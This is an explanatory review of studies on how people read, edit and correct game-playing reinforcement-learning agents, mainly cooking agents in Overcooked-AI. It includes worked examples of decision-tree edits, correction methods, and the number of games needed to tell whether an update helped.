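For example, a cooking agent's decision tree might have a single test: if the pot is full, get a dish; otherwise, get an onion. Here, getting an onion includes putting it in the pot, and getting a dish includes serving the soup. The person playing with the agent notices that they are often standing by the pot while the agent walks over with each onion. They add a rule that the agent should leave the onion on the counter when its partner is nearer the pot.

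Suppose the agent needs 14 steps to fetch an onion and carry it to the pot, but only 10 to fetch one and leave it on the counter. If the partner moves the onions from the counter to the pot, the agent spends 30 steps on each soup instead of 42.

Suppose the partner ignores the onions and waits by the pot with a dish, expecting the agent to fill the pot. The pot isn't full and the partner is closer to it, so the agent leaves an onion on the counter. It then checks the tree again, gets the same answers and fetches another onion. By the end of the round, it has put out 20 onions, or as many as the counter will hold, and the pot is still empty.

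The original tree couldn't get stuck like this, because each onion the agent delivered brought the pot closer to full, which would change the result of the test. After the edit, only the partner can fill the pot. People can catch this kind of problem by checking whether the agent's own actions can make a new rule stop applying.

Adding one more test fixes the tree. The test checks whether there is already an onion on the counter, and if there is, the agent takes the next onion to the pot itself.

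| Tree | Agent's steps per pot if the partner moves the onions | If the partner ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 42 |
| With the counter rule | 30 | The pot never fills |
| With the counter rule and the extra test | 30 | 52 for the first pot, then 42 |

A different repair looks just as sensible but fails because the tree has no memory. If the person told the agent to pick up any onion it sees on the counter and put it in the pot, the agent would put an onion down, immediately see it there and pick it up again. The partner would never get the chance to take it.

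The person who wrote the counter rule knows what the onions are for and will probably pick them up, but someone who takes over halfway through the day doesn't know what they're for. Like self-play, editing can therefore produce a private convention that works for one pair but confuses the next partner.

In the real editor, fetching and placing an item are separate actions, so the tree would also have to test whether the agent is holding an onion. That would make the repaired branch four tests deep, the most the editor allows. The person also couldn't write "the partner is nearer the pot", because none of the 13 available features describes where the cooks are. The closest substitute might be "the partner's hands are empty", which can also be true of a partner at the far end of the kitchen.

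### What each comparison isolates

Paleja and colleagues tested the editor with 50 people aged 18 to 32, most of them engineering students. After a short tutorial, each person played four rounds in each of the two kitchens, with the kitchens in random order. The researchers told them to aim for the highest score in the last round, so the first three were for learning and experimenting.

There were ten people in each of five groups:

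| Group | Agent | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The person reads and edits the tree |
| Retraining | Tree | A program retrains the agent, and the person reads the new tree |
| Reading | Tree | The person reads the tree, which never changes |
| Hidden tree | Tree | The person sees a page with no information about the policy |
| Neural network | Fictitious co-play agent | The same as for the hidden tree |

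In the retraining group, the program used the latest round to update a model of how the person played. It then trained the agent for five minutes with that model as its partner. If the new policy did worse than the old one in simulated games, the agent kept the old one.

The reading and hidden-tree groups had the same agent, so a difference between them would come from seeing the tree. The editing and reading groups both saw a tree, so a difference between them would come mainly from being able to change it. But editors also spent extra time thinking about the game, which could have improved their own play. Comparing editing with retraining shows whether the person or a program makes better changes.

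The neural-network group shows how well people do with a strong partner they can't read or change. It can't isolate the effect of readability, because the network differed from the trees in training and starting skill as well as form.

### Results in the two kitchens

The main analysis used each person's best score from the four rounds:

| | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
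| Neural network | Significantly above all four tree groups | Significantly above retraining, reading and hidden tree, but not editing |
| Editing | Not significantly above any other group | Significantly above reading and hidden tree |
| Reading compared with hidden tree | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Improvement over the four rounds | Not significant in any group | Significant for editing and retraining |

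In Forced Coordination, the editors' scores fell after the first round and rose again later, but neither change was significant over the four rounds, so any explanation is tentative. Paleja and colleagues connect the pattern with a well-known theory that human teams go through a period of friction before they settle into roles. A simpler explanation is that a first edit often breaks something, as the counter rule did, and people need another round or two to repair it.

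In the third and fourth rounds in Forced Coordination, several people who edited the policy outscored everyone who played with the neural network, although the editing group as a whole did significantly worse. So some people could build a better partner than fictitious co-play had produced, while others apparently gained little from editing or made the agent worse.

The usability ratings were just as mixed. The editor averaged 58 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 28, and some people rated it above 75 and others below 35. The participants were mostly engineering students, so other people might well find it harder to use.

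People who said they were familiar with decision trees had higher scores in the last round of Optional Collaboration and improved more over its rounds. The analysis seems to have included all five groups, two of which never saw a tree, so this result may not reflect better editing. Familiarity with trees may partly reflect a more general skill, such as planning or programming. Experience with video games made no significant difference.

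In Optional Collaboration, people also found working with the agent more fluent when they could edit it than when a program retrained it or when the tree was hidden. They rated the edited agent and the neural network about equally, and they generally gave higher ratings to partners that scored higher. In Forced Coordination, the groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

### Why reading the tree did not help

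People who read the tree between rounds scored no better than people who didn't know the agent had one. There are at least three possible reasons, and the study doesn't separate them.

The trees may have been too simple for people to learn much from reading them. A person can probably work out most of what a two-leaf tree does by playing one round, and even someone who has read the tree can't be sure what the agent will fetch next.

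The agent may also have been too weak for the knowledge to matter. Someone who understands a weak partner can avoid its mistakes, but can't make it pick up tomatoes if it never does.

Finally, each group had only ten people. At that size, a standard comparison of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. The study also compared several pairs of groups, and correcting for this makes small differences even harder to detect. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit from reading the tree.

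The Minecraft experiments also found that people understood a robot better with trees but didn't build faster. Together, the two studies suggest that reading a tree is unlikely to improve team performance much by itself, at least for simple policies and short tasks. But people have to read the tree before they can edit it, so reading it may still be useful.

### Weak starts and small groups

The evidence for editing is better than the evidence for reading, but it comes from one kitchen and ten editors. It also relies on each person's best score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean, so this measure favors groups with more variable scores. Editors' scores are likely to vary more because their agent changes between rounds.

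Analyzing only the last round avoids this problem. In Optional Collaboration, the editors still scored significantly higher than the people who only read the tree, but not significantly higher than the hidden-tree group, which had the same agent as the readers. This inconsistency is probably noise, but it shows how little a study with groups this small can establish.

The trained trees were weak, which makes the results hard to interpret. The neural network had an advantage over them that was unrelated to its being unreadable. The people editing the trees also had plenty of room for improvement, since almost any sensible set of rules might have beaten the tree they started with. With a strong starting agent, people would find fewer useful edits and more ways to make it worse.

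The scores don't show whether people were correcting a learned policy or writing a new one. An agent with three leaves has little learned policy to keep, and a person with 16 leaves to fill may simply program the partner they want. That could still be a good way to get a better partner, but it would provide less evidence about the value of explaining what the agent had learned.

A future study could separate some of these possibilities by having half the editors play the last round with an agent that someone else edited. If they do as well as the editors who play with their own agents, the benefit comes from having a better agent. If they do worse, it comes at least partly from knowing what the agent will do or from having fitted it to their own habits.

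Although people could freely edit the agent in Optional Collaboration, Paleja and colleagues found that no group came near the score of the hand-written sharing strategy. A mixed soup earned 50 points and a single-ingredient soup 30, so apart from small bonuses, sharing raises the score only if a mixed soup takes less than about 1.7 times as long to make as a single-ingredient one. People who shared clumsily at first would have seen their scores fall and might have given up.

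They may also have thought of the strategy but failed to express it in the editor, or built it but been too slow in their own part. To find out, an expert could build the best tree the editor allows and test it with a skilled partner. If that team also fell short, the problem would be the features or the size limit. If it did well, users would need more help or more time.

### Finding the rule to change

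Before people can fix a tree, they have to work out which rule caused the problem. The team's score is a poor guide, because a low score may come from the agent fetching the wrong item, the person standing in the way, or both.

Zhang and colleagues give the language model in Co-π-tree more information: a record of the scene at each decision, along with the failed actions and wrong predictions.

The revised trees scored 12 to 19 points more than the unrevised ones in four kitchens, but revision did not help in Forced Coordination. Paleja and colleagues also found no clear benefit from editing in that kitchen, though they used a different version of the game. A rule about what to fetch may do little to help the two cooks match their timing there.

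The same kind of record could help people too. After a round, the editor could highlight the branch behind each of the agent's actions and mark when the agent waited or fetched something nobody used. Nobody seems to have tested this with people.

One round is also weak evidence about an edit. In games with its simulated training partner, the original tree's scores in Optional Collaboration had a standard deviation of 19 points. If a new tree is 10 points better on average and equally variable, it will score lower about 35% of the time when each tree plays a single game. People vary more than simulated partners, so someone who judges each edit by the next score will sometimes discard a good edit.

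Paleja and colleagues suggest checking edited trees for logical inconsistencies and running them in simulation before the next round. A simulation with a partner who ignores the counter would have exposed the problem with the onions in seconds. They also suggest letting people describe changes in ordinary language, which might help those who find trees difficult.

### Few rules with clear features

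A policy has to be short enough for someone to find the faulty rule. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to play Pong, fit a small decision tree to it, and turn the tree into a short Python program that plays in the network's place.

The Pong program had six tests, one of which used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The two heights are 99.9% correlated in normal play, so the program did well despite this mistake, but it played worse in a version of the game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Kohler and colleagues replaced "enemy" with "ball" in that test. Without retraining, the program then played as well as before in the normal game and no longer got worse in the altered one.

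Someone can spot such a mistake among six tests, but hardly anyone would find it among the 1,800 in a drone's tree. Still, having few rules doesn't guarantee that people will understand them. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* measures readability by the number of leaves, but acknowledges that people may find a larger tree with clear features easier to read than a smaller one without them.

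A program for applying fertiliser, also by Kohler and colleagues, illustrates the problem. They fitted it to an expert's rule of giving a maize crop 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The program matched the rule perfectly using only five tests, but one of them checks whether the amount of nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. A farmer who wanted to move the second dose from day 45 to day 50 couldn't simply change 45 to 50, because 45 doesn't appear in the program.

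The program contains such tests because the method can subtract any feature from any other. This is useful in Pong, where the ball's height minus the paddle's height determines which way the paddle should move. But subtracting days from nitrogen gives a number that means nothing to a farmer, even if it separates the cases correctly. Checking that a program behaves well is easier than editing it, because an editor needs features that correspond to what they want to change.

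The policy's features also have to include the relevant facts. Kohler and colleagues point out that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest can't respond to its oxygen level if that level is missing from its features. An editor couldn't write a rule about it either, just as the cooks in the kitchen study couldn't have a rule about who is nearer the pot.

In the study by Kohler and colleagues, 19 machine-learning practitioners rated the Pong program as easier to interpret than policies produced by three other methods. The examples show that a small change can correct a readable policy. Because the researchers made all the edits themselves and the agents played alone, the examples don't show whether an ordinary user would find the right change or whether it would help a partner.

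### Small edits with wide effects

People can edit a tree safely only if they can foresee what else will change. Changing the action in one leaf affects the agent's choices only in situations that lead to that leaf, whereas retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in any situation.

The advantage is smaller in a very short tree, because each leaf covers so many situations. In a tree with one test and two leaves, changing the action at one leaf changes what the agent does in every situation that reaches it. It is usually safer to add a test first and change the action only in the narrower case, but this makes the tree longer and somewhat harder to read.

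A rule's position matters too. In Seaquest, players are meant to rescue divers, according to the manual, but the game rewarded the agent only for destroying enemies. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top of the program that sends the submarine up when a diver is present. The share of games in which it rescued at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. But a rule at the top overrides all the others whenever it applies, including any that would steer the submarine away from an enemy. These figures measure only rescues, not whether the submarine did worse in other ways.

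Even a narrow edit can have wide effects, because it changes which situations the agent gets into afterwards. A standard result in reinforcement learning makes this precise. Let $\pi$ be the old policy, $\pi'$ the edited one, $J$ the average total reward, and $E$ the set of situations in which the edit changed the agent's choice. If the partner's policy stays the same, then

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Bigg[\sum_{t\,:\,s_t \in E} A^{\pi}(s_t, a_t)\Bigg].$$

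Here $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the gain or loss from taking action $a$ once in situation $s$ and then going back to the old policy. The edit is local in the sense that the sum includes only the edited situations. But each situation counts as often as it occurs under the new policy, which can be far more often than under the old one.

In the onion example, leaving one onion on the counter and then going back to the old tree wastes 10 steps if the partner ignores the onion. The edited tree keeps the agent in the situation where the rule applies, so the agent repeats this 20 times and wastes all 200 steps of the round. The extra test limits the loss to 10 steps, because the first onion stays on the counter and the situation arises only once. Someone who tried the new rule once would have seen the same 10-step loss with or without the test.

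The formula also shows why a person shouldn't delete a rule just because the agent seldom uses it. A rare situation can still bring a large gain or loss. The pruning method in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* first tries removing the parts of a tree that the agent visits least. Some of these parts turned out to be crucial for a high reward, so the method restores a part if removing it lowers the reward too far. A cook's rule for stepping aside when two people meet in a corridor may apply only twice in a round, but without it the team could be stuck until the end.

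With a human partner, the formula is only a starting point, because the person may change their behaviour in response to the edit. They might start relying on the onions on the counter and stop fetching their own, which would make the rule more valuable than it first appeared. They might also forget the rule when the kitchen gets busy.

### Starting from a better agent

An agent controlled by a neural network, such as the frozen cook, has no rules to edit. A developer could fit a tree to the network and let people edit the tree, but the edits would affect the agent only if the tree replaced the network. The team would then lose any skill that the tree didn't reproduce.

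That loss can be small. Kohler and colleagues' 64-node programs matched or beat the original neural networks in six of eight Atari games. The games were single-agent, so the result may not carry over to a cook who has to respond to a partner. But it suggests a fairer test of editing than the one in the kitchen study. Researchers could fit a tree to the fictitious co-play agent, check that the tree plays about as well with people, and give it to one group to edit and another only to read. The editors would then start with a capable partner, so a weak starting agent would be a less likely explanation for any improvement.

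## Correcting the agent by feedback or control, and checking the result

People can also correct an agent without reading or rewriting its rules, which matters for agents like the frozen cook. Each kind of correction still requires the person to know something about the agent:

| What the person gives | What they need to know first |
|---|---|
| A better action for a particular moment | When the agent went wrong |
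| A new demonstration of the task | Which part of the task the agent has misunderstood |
| A setting, such as "encourage delivering dishes" | How the setting changes the agent's behaviour |
| An instruction in words | Which words the agent can act on |

### Repairing a policy after a failure

*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) separates two ways of using explanations to improve a policy. In human-in-the-loop correction, people identify bad actions or important situations and supply something better. In automatic refinement, a program does both steps. The survey cites two studies of human-in-the-loop correction.

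In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot to work alone in kitchens adapted from Overcooked-AI, where it made a salad, baked a cake and delivered coffee. They then changed each kitchen so that the learned policy failed. The sliced tomato ran out, only almond flour was left instead of wheat flour, or the robot got stuck on a carpet.

Twenty-eight people, most with little or no programming experience, saw a picture of the kitchen, the actions the robot had completed and the action that failed. They wrote down why it had failed and a rule for avoiding the failure in future.

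| Task | Understood the failure | Gave a correct rule |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 79% | 71% |
| Cake | 71% | 61% |
| Coffee | 82% | 61% |

Participants also tried to build their rule from visual programming blocks. Even those whose written answers were correct struggled with this, so plain language was the easier way to give a correction.

The researchers then turned a correct rule for each task into a shield, a filter that replaces or blocks some of the policy's actions. If $\delta(s,a)$ is the situation that follows from taking action $a$ in situation $s$, the salad shield works like this:

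$$\text{shield}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \delta(s,a) \text{ is not a failure},\\ c(s,a) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $c(s,a)$ is the person's replacement, here chopping a whole tomato. The robot retrained with the shield in place. It relearned the salad task 30% faster than without a shield. It learned to bake the cake after 104 practice runs on average, whereas without a shield it still could not do so reliably after 500. In the coffee task it needed 24 runs, and without a shield it never learned, because its reward included no extra penalty for the carpet.

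The researchers also retrained the robot with wrong answers from the study. One person's salad rule was to fetch a plate and then a tomato slice. Fetching the slice was the action that had failed, so the shield kept triggering itself in an endless loop. A wrong rule for the coffee task sent the robot on a fixed detour of one tile down, one right and one up. The robot learned faster and earned more reward with this rule than with the correct one, but the detour works only in that layout. Someone choosing between the two rules by reward would have kept the wrong one. Van Waveren and colleagues suggest testing each rule in a range of scenarios before using it.

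The participants had little to work out, because a carpet or a missing tomato can be seen in a picture. Coordination failures are harder to see. When two cooks collide in the ring-shaped corridor, the cause is a choice made earlier, at the junction. The frozen cook may never attempt an action that fails, so a robot that asks for help only after a failed action might never ask.

### Choosing which moments to correct

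The survey's other example, *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024), shows people short stretches of an agent's play. For each stretch, a person can pick a moment and give a better action. If $a^L$ is that action, training reduces the loss

$$\max_a \big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a^L,a)\big] - Q(s,a^L),$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for the person's action and a fixed margin for every other action. Suppose a cook at the junction values clockwise at 50 points and counterclockwise at 48, and the person chooses counterclockwise. With a margin of 1, the loss is $51 - 48 = 3$. It reaches zero once the cook values counterclockwise at least 1 point above clockwise.

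The agent then resumes learning from its reward, while the program keeps applying the corrections. This spreads their effect to other situations and can make up for bad advice. In a small test with 500 corrections from real people, the agent averaged 7.83 in Pong, compared with −11.26 for an agent that only imitated the corrections. In a driving game, it crashed in 22% of runs, compared with 41% for the imitating agent.

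These agents acted alone. In a joint task, the reward could undo the correction. If the cook switches to walking counterclockwise while its practice partner still walks clockwise, they will collide, and further training will push the cook back to walking clockwise. The developer would have to change the practice partner as well.

Van Waveren and colleagues used the failed action to choose the situations, and Jiang and colleagues picked stretches of play at random, so neither study used an explanation of the policy to choose them. Random choice can easily miss a coordination habit. For example, the cook described earlier makes five of its 100 decisions at the junction. A person who checks 20 of the 100 at random will see one junction decision on average, and about 32% of the time will see none. Strategy-critical states, the points where strategies diverge, would direct the person to the junction.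 Nobody seems to have tested this way of choosing situations with people.

A program can also pick the moments by measuring the agent's uncertainty. *MoE-DAgger* (2026) pauses a robot arm when a measure of its uncertainty crosses a threshold, and a person takes over to show the right movement. The robot then retrains on its original data and the corrections together. For each of the two tasks, all the corrections came from about two minutes of human control. But a cook that always walks clockwise is not uncertain at the junction, so this method would probably miss the habit its partner most wants to change.

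### Refinement without a person

Automatic refinement uses the explanation to improve the agent without a person reading it. Cheng and colleagues describe one method that looks for the decisive moments in games the agent lost, tries random actions there, and stores any action that turns the loss into a win. Other methods restart training from the moments an explanation program marks as critical. This can make the agent overfit to those moments, so a later method mixes them with ordinary starting positions.

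These methods don't need people's time. A higher score afterwards is some evidence that the program found moments that matter, but not that a person could understand the explanation. Like the automatic revision of branches in Co-π-tree, these methods improve only what the score measures. The score is the same for both directions round the ring, so a preference for one has to come from a person.

### Naming what the robot has not understood

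The most direct evidence that an explanation can improve a correction comes from a study of a robot arm, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026). People demonstrated how to carry a mug across a table. The robot had to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and stay away from a laptop and from people. It learned from the demonstrations how much each requirement mattered.

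If the distance to the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about it, or may have been concentrating on the mug. The robot can't tell which. The program therefore compares each feature's variation with the amount typical when people attend to that feature and when they ignore it. It then names the features that people most likely neglected, in a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations.

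Twelve people gave new demonstrations in three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot do what it had learned so far, and after getting the sentence. With the sentence, the quality of the robot's learned behaviour rose by 0.021 on average, on a scale where the worst and best movements differ by 1. It fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot. Watching was therefore no more useful than having no guidance, even though the participants knew all four goals.

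The gain is small, and the sentence was always correct in this study. The learning program also gave the demonstrations different weights when it had information about what they were meant to show, which may explain some of the gain. Still, the result suggests that replaying a failed game and asking for corrections may not be enough, because people may see that something went wrong without seeing what they need to show the agent.

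### Settings in place of rules

With a controllable agent, the person chooses a behaviour and the agent already knows how to carry it out. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained such agents for Overcooked-AI by a method they call behaviour shaping. Both cooks earn 1 point for every dish that either of them delivers. In each practice game, the program also draws a random weight $\omega_k$ for each of three behaviours: putting an onion in the pot, putting soup in a dish, and delivering it. The agent sees its weights and receives the reward

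$$r' = R + \sum_k \omega_k n_k,$$

where $R$ is the shared reward and $n_k$ is the number of times the agent itself performed behaviour $k$.

Suppose the weight is +1 for onions and −1 for the other two behaviours. If the agent puts in three onions and its partner serves the soup, the agent gets $3 + 1 = 4$. If it serves the soup itself, it gets $3 + 1 - 2 = 2$. It therefore learns to leave the serving to its partner when it is given these weights. A person can later set the weights through a menu with the options "Encourage", "Neutral" and "Discourage".

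In the first experiment, the researchers set all of this agent's weights to zero and had 59 people compare it with a self-play agent, without showing them any settings. Teams delivered significantly more dishes with the new agent in four of five kitchens, and most people preferred it there. The exception was Forced Coordination, where one cook does all three jobs, so changing the weights produced little variety in how the two cooks worked together. In the other kitchens, random weights seem to have worked much like a varied population of practice partners.

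The second experiment tested control. Each of 116 people played in two kitchens, with three rounds for each of three versions of the agent:

- People chose the settings of the controllable version before each round.
- They could see the settings of the fixed version but not change them.
- They could neither see nor change the settings of the hidden version.

They then chose a partner for a tenth round. The table shows how ratings of the first two versions differed from those of the hidden version, on a 21-step scale and adjusted for the team's score.

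| Rating | Fixed, settings visible | Controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.76 | +2.09 |
| Effective | +0.39 (not significant) | +1.55 |
| Enjoyable | +0.18 (not significant) | +1.39 |

People found the agent more predictable when they could see its settings, but they found it more effective and enjoyable only when they could change them. They also chose the controllable version most often for the final round. These results reflect preferences. Because the analysis held the score constant, it doesn't show that control helped teams deliver more dishes.

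In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will give up some performance for a predictable partner. People may also not have known which settings scored best, since they had only three rounds to try them.

Ratings fell when people thought the agent was ignoring its settings, and fell further when they had chosen the settings themselves. People reacted similarly to the speaking agent that kept abandoning its announced subtasks. But participants judged for themselves whether the agent had followed its settings, and someone annoyed with the agent may be quicker to say it had not.

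A setting is safer than a new rule in a tree because the agent has already practised with it, but the designer has to think of it before training. This menu, for example, has no setting for which way to walk round the ring. *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* (Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues, 2024) describes a different kind of control, which lets people change the style of a trained robot's movements while it is running.

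### Using the same words to explain and correct

People can correct an agent more easily if it describes its behaviour in words they can also use to instruct it. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried an early version of this idea. While the agent is learning, a person gives it instructions. The program later reuses them as descriptions:

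1. It records the situations, the rewards and the instruction at each step.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring games, on the assumption that the agent followed its instructions more often in those.
3. It measures how the situation changed over the next 60 steps after each moment, and sorts these changes into groups.
4. It averages the instructions in each group and uses the result as the group's description.

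To describe what the agent is about to do, the program simulates the next 60 steps and finds the matching group. In the test, a game of landing a rocket, the instructions were coded as −1 for "fall to the left", 0 for "fall straight down" and 1 for "fall to the right". A group with the instructions 1, 1, 0 and 1 would average 0.75, or mostly to the right. The program can therefore describe degrees of movement that the instructor never mentioned. Most instructions in a kitchen can't be averaged this way, because nothing lies halfway between "get a dish" and "get an onion".

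Nine students watched the start of 20 landings and predicted where the rocket would come down. The five who saw the descriptions made significantly different predictions from the other four in two landings. The description helped in one and misled people in the other, where the rocket drifted left but the program described it as falling nearly straight. With 20 separate tests at the 5% level, two or more significant results would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the method works.

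In *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021), a bot that plays a copy of *Super Mario Bros.* explains its moves with a sentence template, and people use the same template to correct it. When a person pauses the game and asks about a move, the bot gives the two features of the situation that seem to matter most, along with the danger, the action and the goal. The person corrects the bot by changing these parts with menus. The program then builds a small practice area with the chosen features, where the bot starts with the suggested action and is rewarded only for the suggested goal. After 5 to 30 seconds, the program applies what the bot has learned to every situation with the same features.

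Thirteen people used the system on a level designed to make the bot fail in three places. Twelve got the bot to the end of the level, and eight could make all the changes they wanted. Most said it was very important to find the exact frame where the unwanted behaviour began, which again suggests that explanations should help people find the right moment. The study had no group that made corrections without explanations, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that two corrections with conflicting goals can cause new problems if they apply to similar situations.

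Language models let people instruct an agent without a fixed template. In *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination* (2023), a person writes an instruction, and a language model estimates which actions fit it in each situation. Training then favours those actions while the agent also learns from its reward. In Hanabi, different instructions produced equally strong agents that played differently. People coordinated better with an agent when they knew its instruction, so the instruction that shaped the agent's strategy also served to explain it.

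An instruction like this could set which way an agent walks round the ring when the reward is the same in either direction. But the instruction is applied during training, so changing the agreement requires retraining the agent. It also describes the behaviour someone asked for, which may differ slightly from what the agent learned.

*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) describes a way to correct a robot without retraining it. A person watches the robot fail and writes one sentence, which a program turns into a constant adjustment to the robot's movements. This can fix errors of size and timing, such as stopping too short. It can't change the robot's target or plan, so a sentence like "leave the dishes to me" wouldn't work.

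### Can people tell whether an update helped?

After a correction, somebody has to decide whether to keep the new version. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well people do this. An agent moved around a board collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched it and corrected moves they disagreed with. The program then chose from a small set of ready-made policies the one that matched the most corrections, and offered it as the update. Because nothing was retrained, the researchers could calculate exactly how good each update was.

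The analysis included 280 participants in four groups. One group only got a notice that the agent had changed, and the new version took over automatically. The other three groups saw the old and new versions side by side and chose between them. One of these groups watched both versions on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. The researchers had told them that an update could make the agent worse.

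Across 18 test boards, people chose the better policy most often when they had seen the board with the largest difference. The way an update looked depended heavily on the board:

| | Corrected board | Board with the largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose correctly for the corrected board, when the update helped | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Chose correctly across all boards, when the update did harm | 42.0% | 72.7% |

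People who saw the corrected board recognised harmful updates less often than chance. They probably saw that the agent had followed their advice there and assumed it had improved elsewhere too. They were just as satisfied with what they saw as the people who saw the largest difference, and rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent.

The choices affected which agent people ended up with. Final agents averaged 9.77 points in the group that saw the largest difference, 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the group that got only a notice. When participants could let the agent play for a bonus, the group that saw the largest difference did so significantly more often than the random-board group, but not more often than the other two groups.

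The evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-values suggest, because the tests treat several choices by one person as independent. The program used the exact scoring rule to find the most informative board, but nobody has such a rule for what a real person wants from a partner. A single extreme board can also mislead people, because if an update is slightly better on 17 boards and much worse on one, they will see only that one.

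This agent worked alone, so comparing its versions required only a board. To compare two versions of a cooking agent, a developer would also have to choose how its partner behaves. For example, a replay with the person who wrote the counter rule as the partner would hide the rule's fault.

### How many games a comparison takes

Suppose a team's scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 30$ points from game to game, and a correction adds $\Delta = 20$ points on average, the value of one soup. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the 5% significance level, the number of games needed with each version is about

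$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times 30^2}{20^2} \approx 35.3,$$

or 36 after rounding up. Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The same formula, solved for $\Delta$, gives the smallest gain that a given number of games can reliably detect:

| Games with each version | Smallest gain detected 80% of the time | Chance that a version 20 points better has the higher average |
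|---|---|---|
| 1 | 119 points | 68% |
| 2 | 84 points | 75% |
| 4 | 59 points | 83% |
| 36 | 20 points | over 99% |

These figures assume the standard deviation is already known. Someone who had to estimate it from the same four games could reliably detect only gains well above 59 points.

One round is therefore weak evidence about an edited tree. An edit that lowers the average score by 20 points will also look like an improvement about a third of the time after one round with each version, and about a quarter of the time after two. After several edits, people may have kept some bad ones, discarded some good ones, and be wrong about which rules work.

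Practice also makes the comparison harder. In the Counter Circuit study, people who got no messages improved by about 4.6 points per game. At that rate, someone who played four games with the old version and then four with the new one would score about 18 points more per game with the new one, even if the two were identical. Playing in the order old, new, new, old cancels out the effect of steady improvement.

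Playing 36 games with each version would take over an hour and a half at 80 seconds per game, so most of the comparison has to happen in simulation. The developer can run both versions with the same simulated partners and random events, then compare them game by game. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, 18 pairs are enough to detect the 20-point gain.

One or two rounds with a person are still useful for questions that don't depend on the average score. Someone who has corrected the cook's direction at the junction can see within a round whether it now turns the other way, and will also notice if it freezes or if the pot never fills. To find out whether the correction helps the team, the developer should then repeat the comparison with several people, including some who had no part in making the correction.
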